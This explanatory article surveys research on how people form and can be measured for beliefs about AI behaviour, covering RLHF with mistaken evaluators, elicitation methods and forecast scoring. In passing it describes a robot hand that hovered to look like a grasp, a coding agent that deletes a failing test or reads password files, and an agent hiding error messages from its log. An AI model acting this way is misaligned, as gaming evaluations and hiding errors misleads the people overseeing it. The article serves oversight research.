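# Modelling what people believe about AI behaviour

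## What a model of people's beliefs about an AI is, and what it is for

People respond to an AI system according to what they believe it did, can do and will do next. A person's mental model is their internal picture of the system, which nobody can observe directly. A belief model is an attempt to represent that picture explicitly, including its errors, in a form that somebody else can inspect, test and calculate with. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety study these beliefs because they are often wrong and people still act on them.

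In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgements of evaluators who watched short videos of its attempts and chose the better of two. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) reports that the hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on video. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, attribute the failure to a false belief. The evaluators wanted the right behaviour, but they sometimes thought the hand held the ball when it was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour.

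In this case, the AI behaves, a person observes part of the behaviour, forms a belief from that part, and acts on the belief. The trouble with the robot hand began at the observation, because one camera angle hid the gap between hand and ball. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This changed what people saw without changing what they wanted, but it depended on somebody noticing the illusion first. Better visibility does not always help. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where an evaluator may see every line and still lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

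A more current example comes from Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop. Programmers use a file named .gitignore to list files that Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, should not track. The listed files often contain passwords and access keys. A user who believes that a coding agent (an AI system that reads and edits a project by itself) cannot read these files may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. Sanchez and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not report an incident. The belief is wrong because the list governs Git and does not by itself stop other programs from opening the files. The user may not notice the mistake, because the agent's answer can look the same whether or not it read the file.

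### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in the 1940s that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide action. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts his standard example, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts that forecast the tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird and others developed a separate theory of mental models, at first to explain how people understand what they hear and read. In this theory, people build a model of the situation the words describe and draw conclusions from it.

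The theory also predicts particular mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most people confidently conclude that she is looking at the TV. This does not follow, because the statement about Mark could be the true one while Jane kneels by the fire and looks at something else. Johnson-Laird and Ragni attribute the error to people's quick, intuitive models, which represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to model other people's beliefs, because an outsider can hope to predict an error that most people make in the same way.

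Researchers in human-computer interaction borrowed the concept of a mental model to describe how people think about devices and software. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems and found that the field uses the term loosely. Older work distinguished between knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works inside. Studies of AI have also found people using analogies and picturing the system as something like a person.

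The other ancestor is theory of mind, the capacity to ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have it. A user may apply this capacity to an AI by ascribing intentions to it, and whoever builds a belief model then applies it to the user by ascribing that belief to them. The belief model can be accurate even if the user is wrong about the AI.

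### What the beliefs are about

People hold several kinds of beliefs about an AI, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another. The table uses an invented example in which a user has asked a coding agent to fix a program that fails its tests.

| Belief about | The user thinks | What may be the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI did | It repaired the fault | It deleted the test that exposed the fault |
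| What it can do | It cannot open files on the ignore list | It can open them |
| What it will do next | It will ask before publishing the change | It will publish at once |
| What it aims at | It is trying to make the program correct | Its training rewarded passing tests |
| What kind of thing it is | It is a colleague who would feel bad about a mistake | No evidence supports that picture |

Much of the research concentrates on ability. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, defines a user's mental model as an understanding of the system's strengths, weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. That definition suits a translation tool, where the user mostly needs to know when the output will be bad, but it fits an agent less well. A user may know that an agent can delete a folder and still be wrong about whether it will, because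 predicting its next action also depends on what the user thinks it is trying to do. The same behaviour can also support different guesses about an agent's aims. An agent that is trying to write correct code and one that is trying to pass tests may do identical things until they meet a test they can pass by cheating.

Beliefs also differ in scale. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) cites a study of a collaborative game in which players' mental models of an AI partner had three components: how it behaves in general, what it knows about various topics, and how it behaves in an individual output. Someone can believe that chatbots often invent references, which is a belief about general behaviour, without doubting the particular reference on the screen.

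There is experimental evidence that people's beliefs about the nature of an AI affect at least what they say. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, who read descriptions of an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised moral consideration for AIs more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous did more to raise the sense of threat. Participants who read about a sentient AI also inferred that it was autonomous, more strongly than those who read about an autonomous AI inferred that it was sentient. Effects on support for regulation were absent or inconsistent. Participants were reacting to short written descriptions, so the experiments show that such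 beliefs can change attitudes, but not how much they matter to somebody who uses a system every day.

### Belief, trust, preference and reliance

Of the concepts close to belief, trust is the one most often mistaken for it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, separates the concepts into a sequence in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output without checking or replacing it. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

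It is hard to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See treat this as misplaced trust. But the crew's inaction alone would also fit a crew that doubted the system and failed to act on those doubts, which would need a different remedy.

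People can rely heavily on an AI while doubting its accuracy, so heavy use does not prove that they believe its answers. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI and talked about where they go for help. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI heavily despite doubting its accuracy, because it was available at any hour and would not judge them. One student who knew that AI makes mistakes said: "I use it way more than I probably should." The sample is too small to show how common this is, and "reliance" here is self-reported and includes turning to the AI for help at all, which is broader than acting on an answer unchecked.

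Records of conversations have the same limit. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next but leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Researchers therefore need to measure beliefs separately, for example by asking people to predict what a system will do.

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) discusses a philosophical view that distinguishes trust from reliance. On this view, relying on a technology means acting on the probability that it will work, while trusting another party means attributing goodwill or obligation to it, which is why a breach of trust can feel like betrayal. If that is right, a user who feels betrayed by a chatbot probably had a belief about what kind of thing it is, as well as about how often it errs.

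Preference is what the person wants. Two users who both believe that a coding agent will read their password file may react differently. One lets the agent continue because the file contains only dummy passwords, while the other stops it. In the robot hand example, the evaluators' preference for grasping was sound, but their belief about the video was false. Their clicks on the better-looking clip did not record the preference and the belief separately.

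### How a click becomes a lesson

The training method in the robot-hand case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour.

A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one episode, such as every position of the hand and ball from start to finish. An observation is the part or rendering of the trajectory that the person sees, here a video from one angle. Technical papers on reinforcement learning often use "observation" for what the AI receives from its surroundings. A policy is the rule by which the AI chooses an action in each situation, and training changes this rule. The return function gives each trajectory the score it would get under a person's values if the person fully understood it. Nobody has this function written down, so it has to be inferred.

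*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) inferred a stand-in for people's preferences from their comparisons of an AI's behaviour. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said that they could not compare them. A neural network learned a score that best explained these choices, and the AI learned to earn a high score. People then judged new clips. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour.

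Going from choices to scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the softmax choice rule: people choose better-seeming options more often, but not always. For two clips A and B,

P(person chooses A) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the better clip 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with a difference in points standing for a probability of winning.

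In an invented example with the robot hand, an evaluator values grasping the ball at 3 points, reaching for it and narrowly missing at 1, and hovering in front of it at 0. Clip A shows the hovering hand and clip B the near miss. An evaluator who understood both clips would choose A with probability 1 / (1 + 2.718), or 27%. An evaluator who mistakes the hovering for a grasp gives A 3 points instead of 0 and chooses it 88% of the time. A score learned from that 88% without accounting for the mistake would put hovering 2 points above a near miss, although by the evaluator's own values it belongs 1 point below. With a record of what the evaluator believed, the same 88% supports the correct conclusion that a grasp is worth 2 points more than a near miss.

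Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip even when the difference between two clips is extreme. In the example, this lowers 88% to about 84%. It doesn't correct the error caused by the hand. Random slips go in both directions and average out over many comparisons, but a misleading camera angle pushes evaluators the same way each time, so collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong score look better supported. The formula in their paper assigns scores to what the agent did and has no term for what the person thought it did.

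### Three uses, and what each needs

People build belief models to predict reactions, interpret feedback, and design behaviour. A model that serves one of these purposes may be of little help with another.

A company about to release a coding agent might want to predict how many users will leave passwords where the agent can reach them. To do this, it needs a model that reproduces users' beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and connects those beliefs to action through what users want and what constrains them. That connection needs its own evidence. The students studied by Pal and colleagues had a low opinion of AI, and a forecast based on that opinion alone would have wrongly predicted that they rarely used it. For some purposes, a model only needs to get the proportions right across a population, without capturing what any particular user thinks.

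Interpreting feedback requires a narrower but more detailed model of beliefs. The analyst already has the evaluator's reaction and needs to know what the evaluator believed when making each judgement. Lang and Forré propose to assign the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed in, so that if the evaluator mistook the hovering hand for a grasping one, the praise counts as praise for grasping. They consider it unrealistic that anyone holds probabilities over whole sequences of events, so they represent beliefs as strengths of features, which are properties of behaviour that a person cares about, such as correctness or safety. Their formal theory of mistaken evaluators also covers what the feedback still leaves undetermined. The correction can introduce an error if the evaluator saw that the hand was hovering and liked what it did anyway, because it then credits a grasp that the evaluator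 never had in mind.

For design, the model has to describe how a belief would change if the behaviour or the display changed. For example, it should predict whether a list of the files that the agent opened would correct the belief about .gitignore, or whether users would stop reading the list within a week. Designers cannot learn this from a record of what users believe today, so they need experiments that vary what people see. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* brings together controlled studies showing that explanations can increase reliance on AI advice without improving the decisions that people and AI reach together, and that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer weakly. A rise in trust therefore does not show that people's beliefs became more accurate, so designers have to check accuracy directly.

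## Measuring what people expect an AI to do

To check whether a person's beliefs about an AI are accurate, a researcher has to compare what the person expects the AI to do with what it does. The researcher can run the AI to see what it does. The person's expectations are harder to measure because their answers depend partly on how the researcher asks.

Researchers call measuring people's expectations of an AI "elicitation". Sanchez and colleagues, in the workshop proposal with the .gitignore example, sort the methods into four families: interviews and open questions led by the researcher; methods led by the participant, such as thinking aloud or explaining the system back to the researcher; structured judgements, such as comprehension scales and predictions; and things the participant makes, such as a drawing or a sorted set of cards. The methods rest on different assumptions about what a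 mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. For example, an interviewer assumes that people can put their beliefs into words, while a researcher who asks for predictions assumes only that the beliefs affect the predictions.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 review of 88 studies, found that the type of system and the customs of each research community shaped how researchers measured mental models more than theory did, especially in work on explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assist vehicles. The review offers nine guidelines meant to make researchers choose their methods more deliberately. It also found that some studies evaluate what people understand about one system, while others probe lay theories about a whole class of systems. A researcher can check a belief about one coding agent by running that agent, but no single test can settle whether a belief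 about "AI" is right.

### Interviews, scales, drawings and cards

Interviews and open questions suit the start of a project, when the researcher does not yet know which beliefs matter. Asking programmers what a coding agent can see while it works might bring up the mistaken belief about .gitignore. A questionnaire would include that belief only if its author had already thought of it. But people can speak fluently about a system they understand poorly. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to evaluating explanations of AI systems, warns that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Interviews are also slow to conduct and analyse, so samples tend to be small.

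In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they use the system. This captures expectations as they guide action, such as "it'll ask me before it deletes anything". It misses whatever people do without comment, and having to talk may change how they work. Thinking aloud is a good choice when the researcher wants to know what someone expected just before something went wrong. Researchers can also ask people questions while they do another task, such as searching the web. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes this practice as common.

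In teach-back, the participant explains the system as if to a newcomer. Gaps in their understanding show up quickly, because they have to say something about every step between the request and the result. However, people learn by explaining, as *Metrics for Explainable AI* notes, so the exercise may improve their mental model. A researcher who also wants to measure what participants believed beforehand should put the teach-back last.

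Comprehension scales are fixed sets of statements that participants rate or mark as true or false. Hundreds of people can answer the same items, so a scale is the right tool for measuring how common each belief is once interviews have shown which beliefs vary. A scale cannot pick up a belief that nobody wrote an item for. The wording of an item also affects what it measures. "I understand how this agent works" mostly measures confidence, while "the agent can open files that Git ignores" has an answer that the researcher can check.

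Drawings are useful for measuring beliefs about a system's parts and how they connect, for example whether an agent works entirely on the user's laptop or sends files to a company's servers. Lee and Lee (2022), cited in the workshop proposal, used drawings to study how people picture the surroundings of conversational agents such as Alexa. A diagram can show any kind of relation between parts, but it takes time to make and shows little about how likely the person thinks the system is to fail.

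In card sorting, participants group cards that name tasks or functions, and the groups show which ones they regard as alike. If someone puts "fix a failing test" and "find a security hole" in one pile, seeing an AI succeed at fixing tests may lead them to expect more of its security work. The piles do not show whether the person thinks the AI can do either task. A finer version asks people to rate how closely each pair of items is related, but the number of ratings grows quickly. UX Magazine's *measuring users mental models* notes that n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five items need 10 ratings and 15 need 105.

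In a prediction test, people say what the system will do in particular cases. The test is quick, and the researcher can check the answers against what the system does. It reveals less about people's reasoning, since two people can make the same prediction for different reasons. Well-chosen cases partly solve this problem. UX Magazine recounts how Stephen Payne asked people to predict what a cash machine would do with various inputs, and found that their beliefs about what information a debit card stores varied widely. With a coding agent, the researcher could ask users to predict whether it will complete a task that requires a password stored in an ignored file. Their predictions should show whether they think the agent can open the file.

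### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

A functional mental model covers what a system does and how to use it. A structural model also covers how the system works inside. For example, a driver with a functional model of adaptive cruise control knows which button turns it on. One with a structural model also knows that the car judges distance with a sensor, and so may guess that heavy rain will interfere with it. Researchers have to decide which model they are asking about, because a person can score well on one and badly on the other.

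*From Use to Oversight*, by Rismani and colleagues, tested whether people oversee an AI writing assistant better when they know how it works. The 48 participants had little experience of such assistants. Half watched a video on how to use one, and the other half watched a video that also explained how it worked. Everyone then wrote a cover letter under time pressure, with an assistant that the researchers had set up to make some suggestions with spelling or grammatical errors. The group that had learned how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept a higher share of the flawed suggestions.

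Rismani and colleagues suggest that feeling knowledgeable may have led to too much trust. The result should be treated with caution because they had predicted the opposite, and their pilot with eight people had found the opposite. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted contained grammatical errors, against 11% for the structural group. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to use a comprehension score as a proxy for good oversight. Asking both groups how many suggestions they expected to contain errors would help to explain the result, by separating people who expected correct suggestions from people who expected errors but failed to look for them.

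### A prediction test, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether its programmers have realistic expectations of a coding agent. The researcher starts by sampling from the tasks that the programmers would actually give the agent. If the researcher instead picks tasks that the agent memorably failed, even a well-informed programmer will look overconfident. The researcher must also decide in advance what counts as success, for example that the program passes its tests and that the agent has not deleted or weakened any of them.

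The next step is to choose what evidence participants see. They might see nothing, one earlier piece of the agent's work, a record of 50 past tasks, or the agent's explanation of its plan. Everyone in a group should see the same kind of evidence, so that researchers can compare groups to see how the evidence affected people's beliefs.

Participants then give a probability of success for each task before they learn the outcome. A probability is more informative than a yes or no, because people who say 0.55 and 0.99 would both answer yes. Finally, the researcher runs the same version of the agent on the same tasks and scores the forecasts.

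A common way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

In an invented example, a programmer gives an agent a 0.9 probability of succeeding at each of ten tasks, and it succeeds at seven. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so her score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Someone who always said 0.7 would do better, scoring (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who knew nothing about the agent and always said 0.5 would score 0.25, the same as the programmer.

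Because she gave every task the same number, her score of 0.25 is the sum of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 for overconfidence about the average success rate and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for not knowing which tasks will fail. To score below 0.21, she would have to distinguish the tasks likely to succeed from those likely to fail. If she had said 0.9 for the seven successes and 0.4 for the three failures, she would have scored 0.055.

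Calibration and discrimination are separate skills, and researchers measure them separately. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates. To compute expected calibration error, researchers group similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in the group. If an AI succeeds on 70% of tasks, always forecasting 0.9 gives an error of 0.2, and always forecasting 0.7 gives an error of 0. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. A person who always forecasts 0.7 is perfectly calibrated in this example but can't tell which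 pieces of work need checking.

The Brier score also gives participants a reason to be honest, if the researcher pays them according to it. Someone who believes that each task has a 0.7 chance of success can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming 0.9 would worsen the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty would worsen it to 0.30.

Ten tasks are too few to judge anyone's predictions. If the agent's true success rate were 0.9, it would succeed on seven or fewer of ten tasks about 7% of the time. The comparison with 0.7 is also slightly unfair, because nobody knew that success rate beforehand. The success rate on a separate batch of tasks would be a fairer baseline. Researchers can use the same scoring method to grade their model of the person, with the person's answers or actions as the outcomes.

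### Generalising from one answer

People often have to decide whether to use an AI for a task they have never seen it attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from what they have seen an AI do. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed large language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures how much seeing that answer changed their expectations.

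The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, one of exam-style questions in subjects from mathematics to law and one of problems chosen to be difficult for language models. Each participant judged 15 pairs, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgements in total. People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. This made the survey more efficient, but it also made the share of changed beliefs in the data a poor guide to how often people change their minds in everyday use. Asking for the same probability twice in quick succession may also encourage people to repeat their first answer.

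The changes followed a pattern. BERT could predict which new pairs changed people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a baseline given only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour makes people doubt the AI on a hard chemistry question, but a right answer should barely affect what they expect.

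This way of generalising is sensible when judging people, since someone who fails at easy questions usually fails at hard ones too, but it works less well for language models. Participants who saw Llama-2 (70B) correctly answer a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can do worse in use. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. If the same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it, say, ten questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 20 out of 30 right, even though it can answer every question the first model can.

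To see whether this happens in practice, they compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models: Alpaca, three sizes of Llama-2, Mistral, StripedHyena, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their accuracy measure rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and the weight given to wrong answers can vary. When both kinds of error counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca worst, at 0.466. When wrong answers were weighted so heavily that a user should want 99% confidence before using the model, GPT-4 came last at 0.379 and Alpaca first at 0.392.

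The reversal is the study's best-known finding, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The gap at the 99% level is only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates rather than new answers from people. The measure also favours extreme forecasts. If a model is right 70% of the time and errors count equally, an accurate forecast of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.70. The researchers repeated the comparison with a measure that favours accurate probabilities and reported similar results. The study better supports the conclusion that people generalise in regular ways that often do not match how the models perform.

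### Judging an answer on the screen

People also often have to decide whether to believe an answer that an AI has already given. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each of 301 people in the United States 40 questions with a language model's answers. In the main conditions, the answers came with explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users normally don't see these probabilities.

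GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o (specifically the smaller gpt-4o-mini) answered short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table shows how well each source of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC.

| Model and question type | Model's own confidence | People who read the explanation |
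| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling which of the models' answers were wrong, even though the models' internal numbers contained useful information about this. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

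The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. The researchers chose similar numbers of questions at most levels of model confidence, and on this mix the models were right only 55%, 50% and 63% of the time. Someone who knew roughly how well a model does on ordinary questions could still look overconfident on these. The question mix explains the poor AUC less well, since a person can misjudge a model's average accuracy and still recognise its weaker answers.

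In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People thought an answer was less likely to be right when it began with "I am not sure". They thought it was more likely to be right when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

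The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that says how sure it is. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but the participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask a colleague, which these participants could not do.

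No one seems to have directly replicated either study on the models of 2025 and 2026. In related work, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people who saw a language model's answers became more confident in their own, especially when they also saw how confident the model was. This finding concerns people's confidence in themselves rather than their beliefs about the AI.

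More recent work has tested how well models judge their own answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a better Brier score for its confidence in its answers (0.103) than the older Claude Sonnet 4 (0.251). But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of models' confidence at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and all three models in the 2024 experiment also fall in that range. With an AUC in that range, even an assistant that reported its confidence perfectly would leave users with many errors they could not spot. These results don't show whether people have become better at judging when to believe a model. People may have learned some caution from years of use, but wrong answers may also have become more convincing because models write better.

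### When the measurement goes wrong

People may not act on the beliefs they state. A programmer might say that an agent has a 0.9 chance of success and then check every line of its work. One remedy is to add a decision that affects the participant's score. Suppose that participants lose 1 point for checking a task and 5 points for missing an error. Checking improves their expected score only if the chance of an error is above 0.2, so a participant who says 0.9 and still checks is acting as if the chance of success were below 0.8. But she may be checking because she dislikes risk or enjoys reading code, so the decision does not reveal her "true" belief either.

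Questions can also create the beliefs they are supposed to measure. Many users have probably never thought about whether a coding agent can read ignored files. When a researcher asks them, they come up with an answer on the spot, and some will be more careful with their passwords afterwards. It helps to ask open questions before specific ones, offer "I have never thought about it" as an answer, and leave some users out of the questioning so that their later behaviour can be compared with that of the others.

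Language models may be poor substitutes for human respondents in these studies. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had revised their opinions on discussion topics after reading Reddit comments. All six models failed to reproduce people's starting opinions, and they changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts. The topics did not include beliefs about AI, but changing opinions too often would distort the results of a study like that of Vafa and colleagues, whose participants usually did not change their estimates at all.

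A company may update an agent after people predict its behaviour but before the researcher runs it, so a belief that was accurate when recorded may get a bad score. Researchers should record the agent's version and settings, and run it soon after collecting the forecasts. They should also run each task several times, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time. If it succeeds in seven runs out of ten, 0.7 is an accurate estimate of its chance of success on that task, but a single run would make that estimate look too high or too low.

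Agents do much of their work in files, applications and websites where users don't see it. A programmer may correctly predict that an agent will repair a program without expecting it to read a password file along the way. Researchers who asked her only whether the agent would succeed would count her as well informed. They therefore also need to ask about the steps, such as which files the agent will open and whether it will ask before publishing anything, and score the answers against a log of what the agent did.

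## Representing those beliefs formally and updating them

A programmer's answers in a prediction test cover only the tasks in that test. To work out what she would expect the AI to do on other tasks, or how seeing it fail would change her mind, a researcher has to represent her beliefs formally. The representation can be as simple as a single probability or as detailed as a full model of the goals and beliefs she attributes to the AI. More detailed representations can express more kinds of mistake, but they need more data and more assumptions about how people reason.

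### One probability per task

The simplest belief model stores one number for each kind of task, such as a 0.8 chance that a coding agent will fix a failing test. A prediction test measures this number directly, but not how firmly the person holds the belief. Someone who has watched the agent attempt hundreds of tasks and someone who has only heard a colleague praise it may both say 0.8. A few failures should lower the second person's estimate much more than the first's.

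A Beta distribution records how firmly someone holds a belief about the chance of success. Its two parameters, a and b, work like counts of remembered successes and failures. The expected chance of success is a / (a + b), and a larger a + b means a firmer belief. Each new success adds 1 to a, and each new failure adds 1 to b. This update follows from Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, when every attempt has the same unknown chance of success.

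In an invented example, a programmer's belief about an agent's success rate starts as Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 8/10 = 0.80. She then sees the agent succeed three times and fail three times. Her belief becomes Beta(11,5), with a mean of 11/16, or about 0.69. If she had started with Beta(80,20), which also has a mean of 0.80, the same six attempts would have lowered the mean only to about 0.78.

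A researcher can estimate firmness by asking for a probability before and after showing someone the same outcomes. If the programmer says 0.80 before seeing those six attempts and 0.75 after, she revised her belief as if she had started with 30 remembered attempts, or Beta(24,6).

This representation fails when people carry what they learn from one task to another. With a separate number for each task, watching the agent fail at fixing tests would not change what the programmer expects of its security work. Vafa and colleagues found that people do generalise between tasks, and in regular ways.

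### Separating ability from difficulty

Exam designers use item response theory to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, applied it to people's beliefs about AI. They gave each person's picture of an AI a perceived ability, a, and gave each set of questions a perceived difficulty, d. What the person expects then depends on the gap a − d. For a single question, a common version is

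perceived chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

This is the softmax choice rule again, with ability and difficulty in place of the scores of two clips, so equal values give 50%.

Because performance on many tasks depends on the same ability, a result on one task changes expectations about the others. Suppose a person thinks an AI's ability is either 2 or 0, with equal probability. She gives it a 31% chance of answering a hard question (difficulty 2) correctly. If she sees it get an easy question (difficulty −2) right, that chance rises only to 32%, because even a weak AI would probably have got it right. If it gets the easy question wrong, her estimate for the hard one falls to 17%. Vafa and colleagues found the same asymmetry in people's judgements, with wrong answers changing beliefs more often than right ones.

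Kelly and colleagues tested the approach on 203 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. The researchers had chosen the AI systems to match the other people's accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after each estimate.

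Workers who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person by only 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. A firmly held starting belief could also produce such a gap under the Beta rule, so slow learning alone does not show that people reason badly.

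Kelly and colleagues then asked whether people think of an AI as having one ability or several. They fitted one model with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each of the four topics, and tested both on each person's last four sets. The single-ability model gave a typical probability of about 16% to the score a person went on to state, against 18% for the four-ability model and 8% for guessing evenly among the 13 possible scores. People therefore distinguish an AI's strengths from its weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than another person's, although the true scores of AIs and people varied across topics in much the same way.

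The workers also seemed to estimate an AI's ability differently from another person's. The model that best predicted their estimates of other people started from the worker's estimate of their own ability and added a difference. For AI, a model that left out this self-estimate predicted slightly better.

The experiment took place in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the starting expectations it measured are probably out of date. Its method is still useful, but it needs many judgements from each person and covers only how well an AI performs. For example, an agent that reports its failure could have the same ability score as one that deletes a test to hide it.

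### Representing what the AI did or will do

A researcher who wants to predict whether a user expects an agent to delete a test needs a representation that includes actions. One such representation is an imagined policy, the rule the user thinks the AI follows, which gives an expected action for every situation. It can express the belief that an agent will always ask before publishing a change. A questionnaire can cover only a few situations, so the researcher has to fill in most of the policy by assumption.

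A belief about a finished episode can be modelled as a probability for each trajectory that might have produced what the person saw. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) applies this to an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. An empty log could mean that the agent hid an error or that no error occurred. The probability the person gives to each explanation can depend on the circumstances. For example, they may be more suspicious of an entirely empty log than of one that shows nothing further after a successful installation.

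These probabilities can express suspicion and doubt, which a single best guess cannot. But the number of possible trajectories grows very quickly with their length. An agent that chooses among four actions ten times can follow 1,048,576 trajectories (4¹⁰). Nobody could ask a user about each one, and Lang and Forré argue that people do not think this way.

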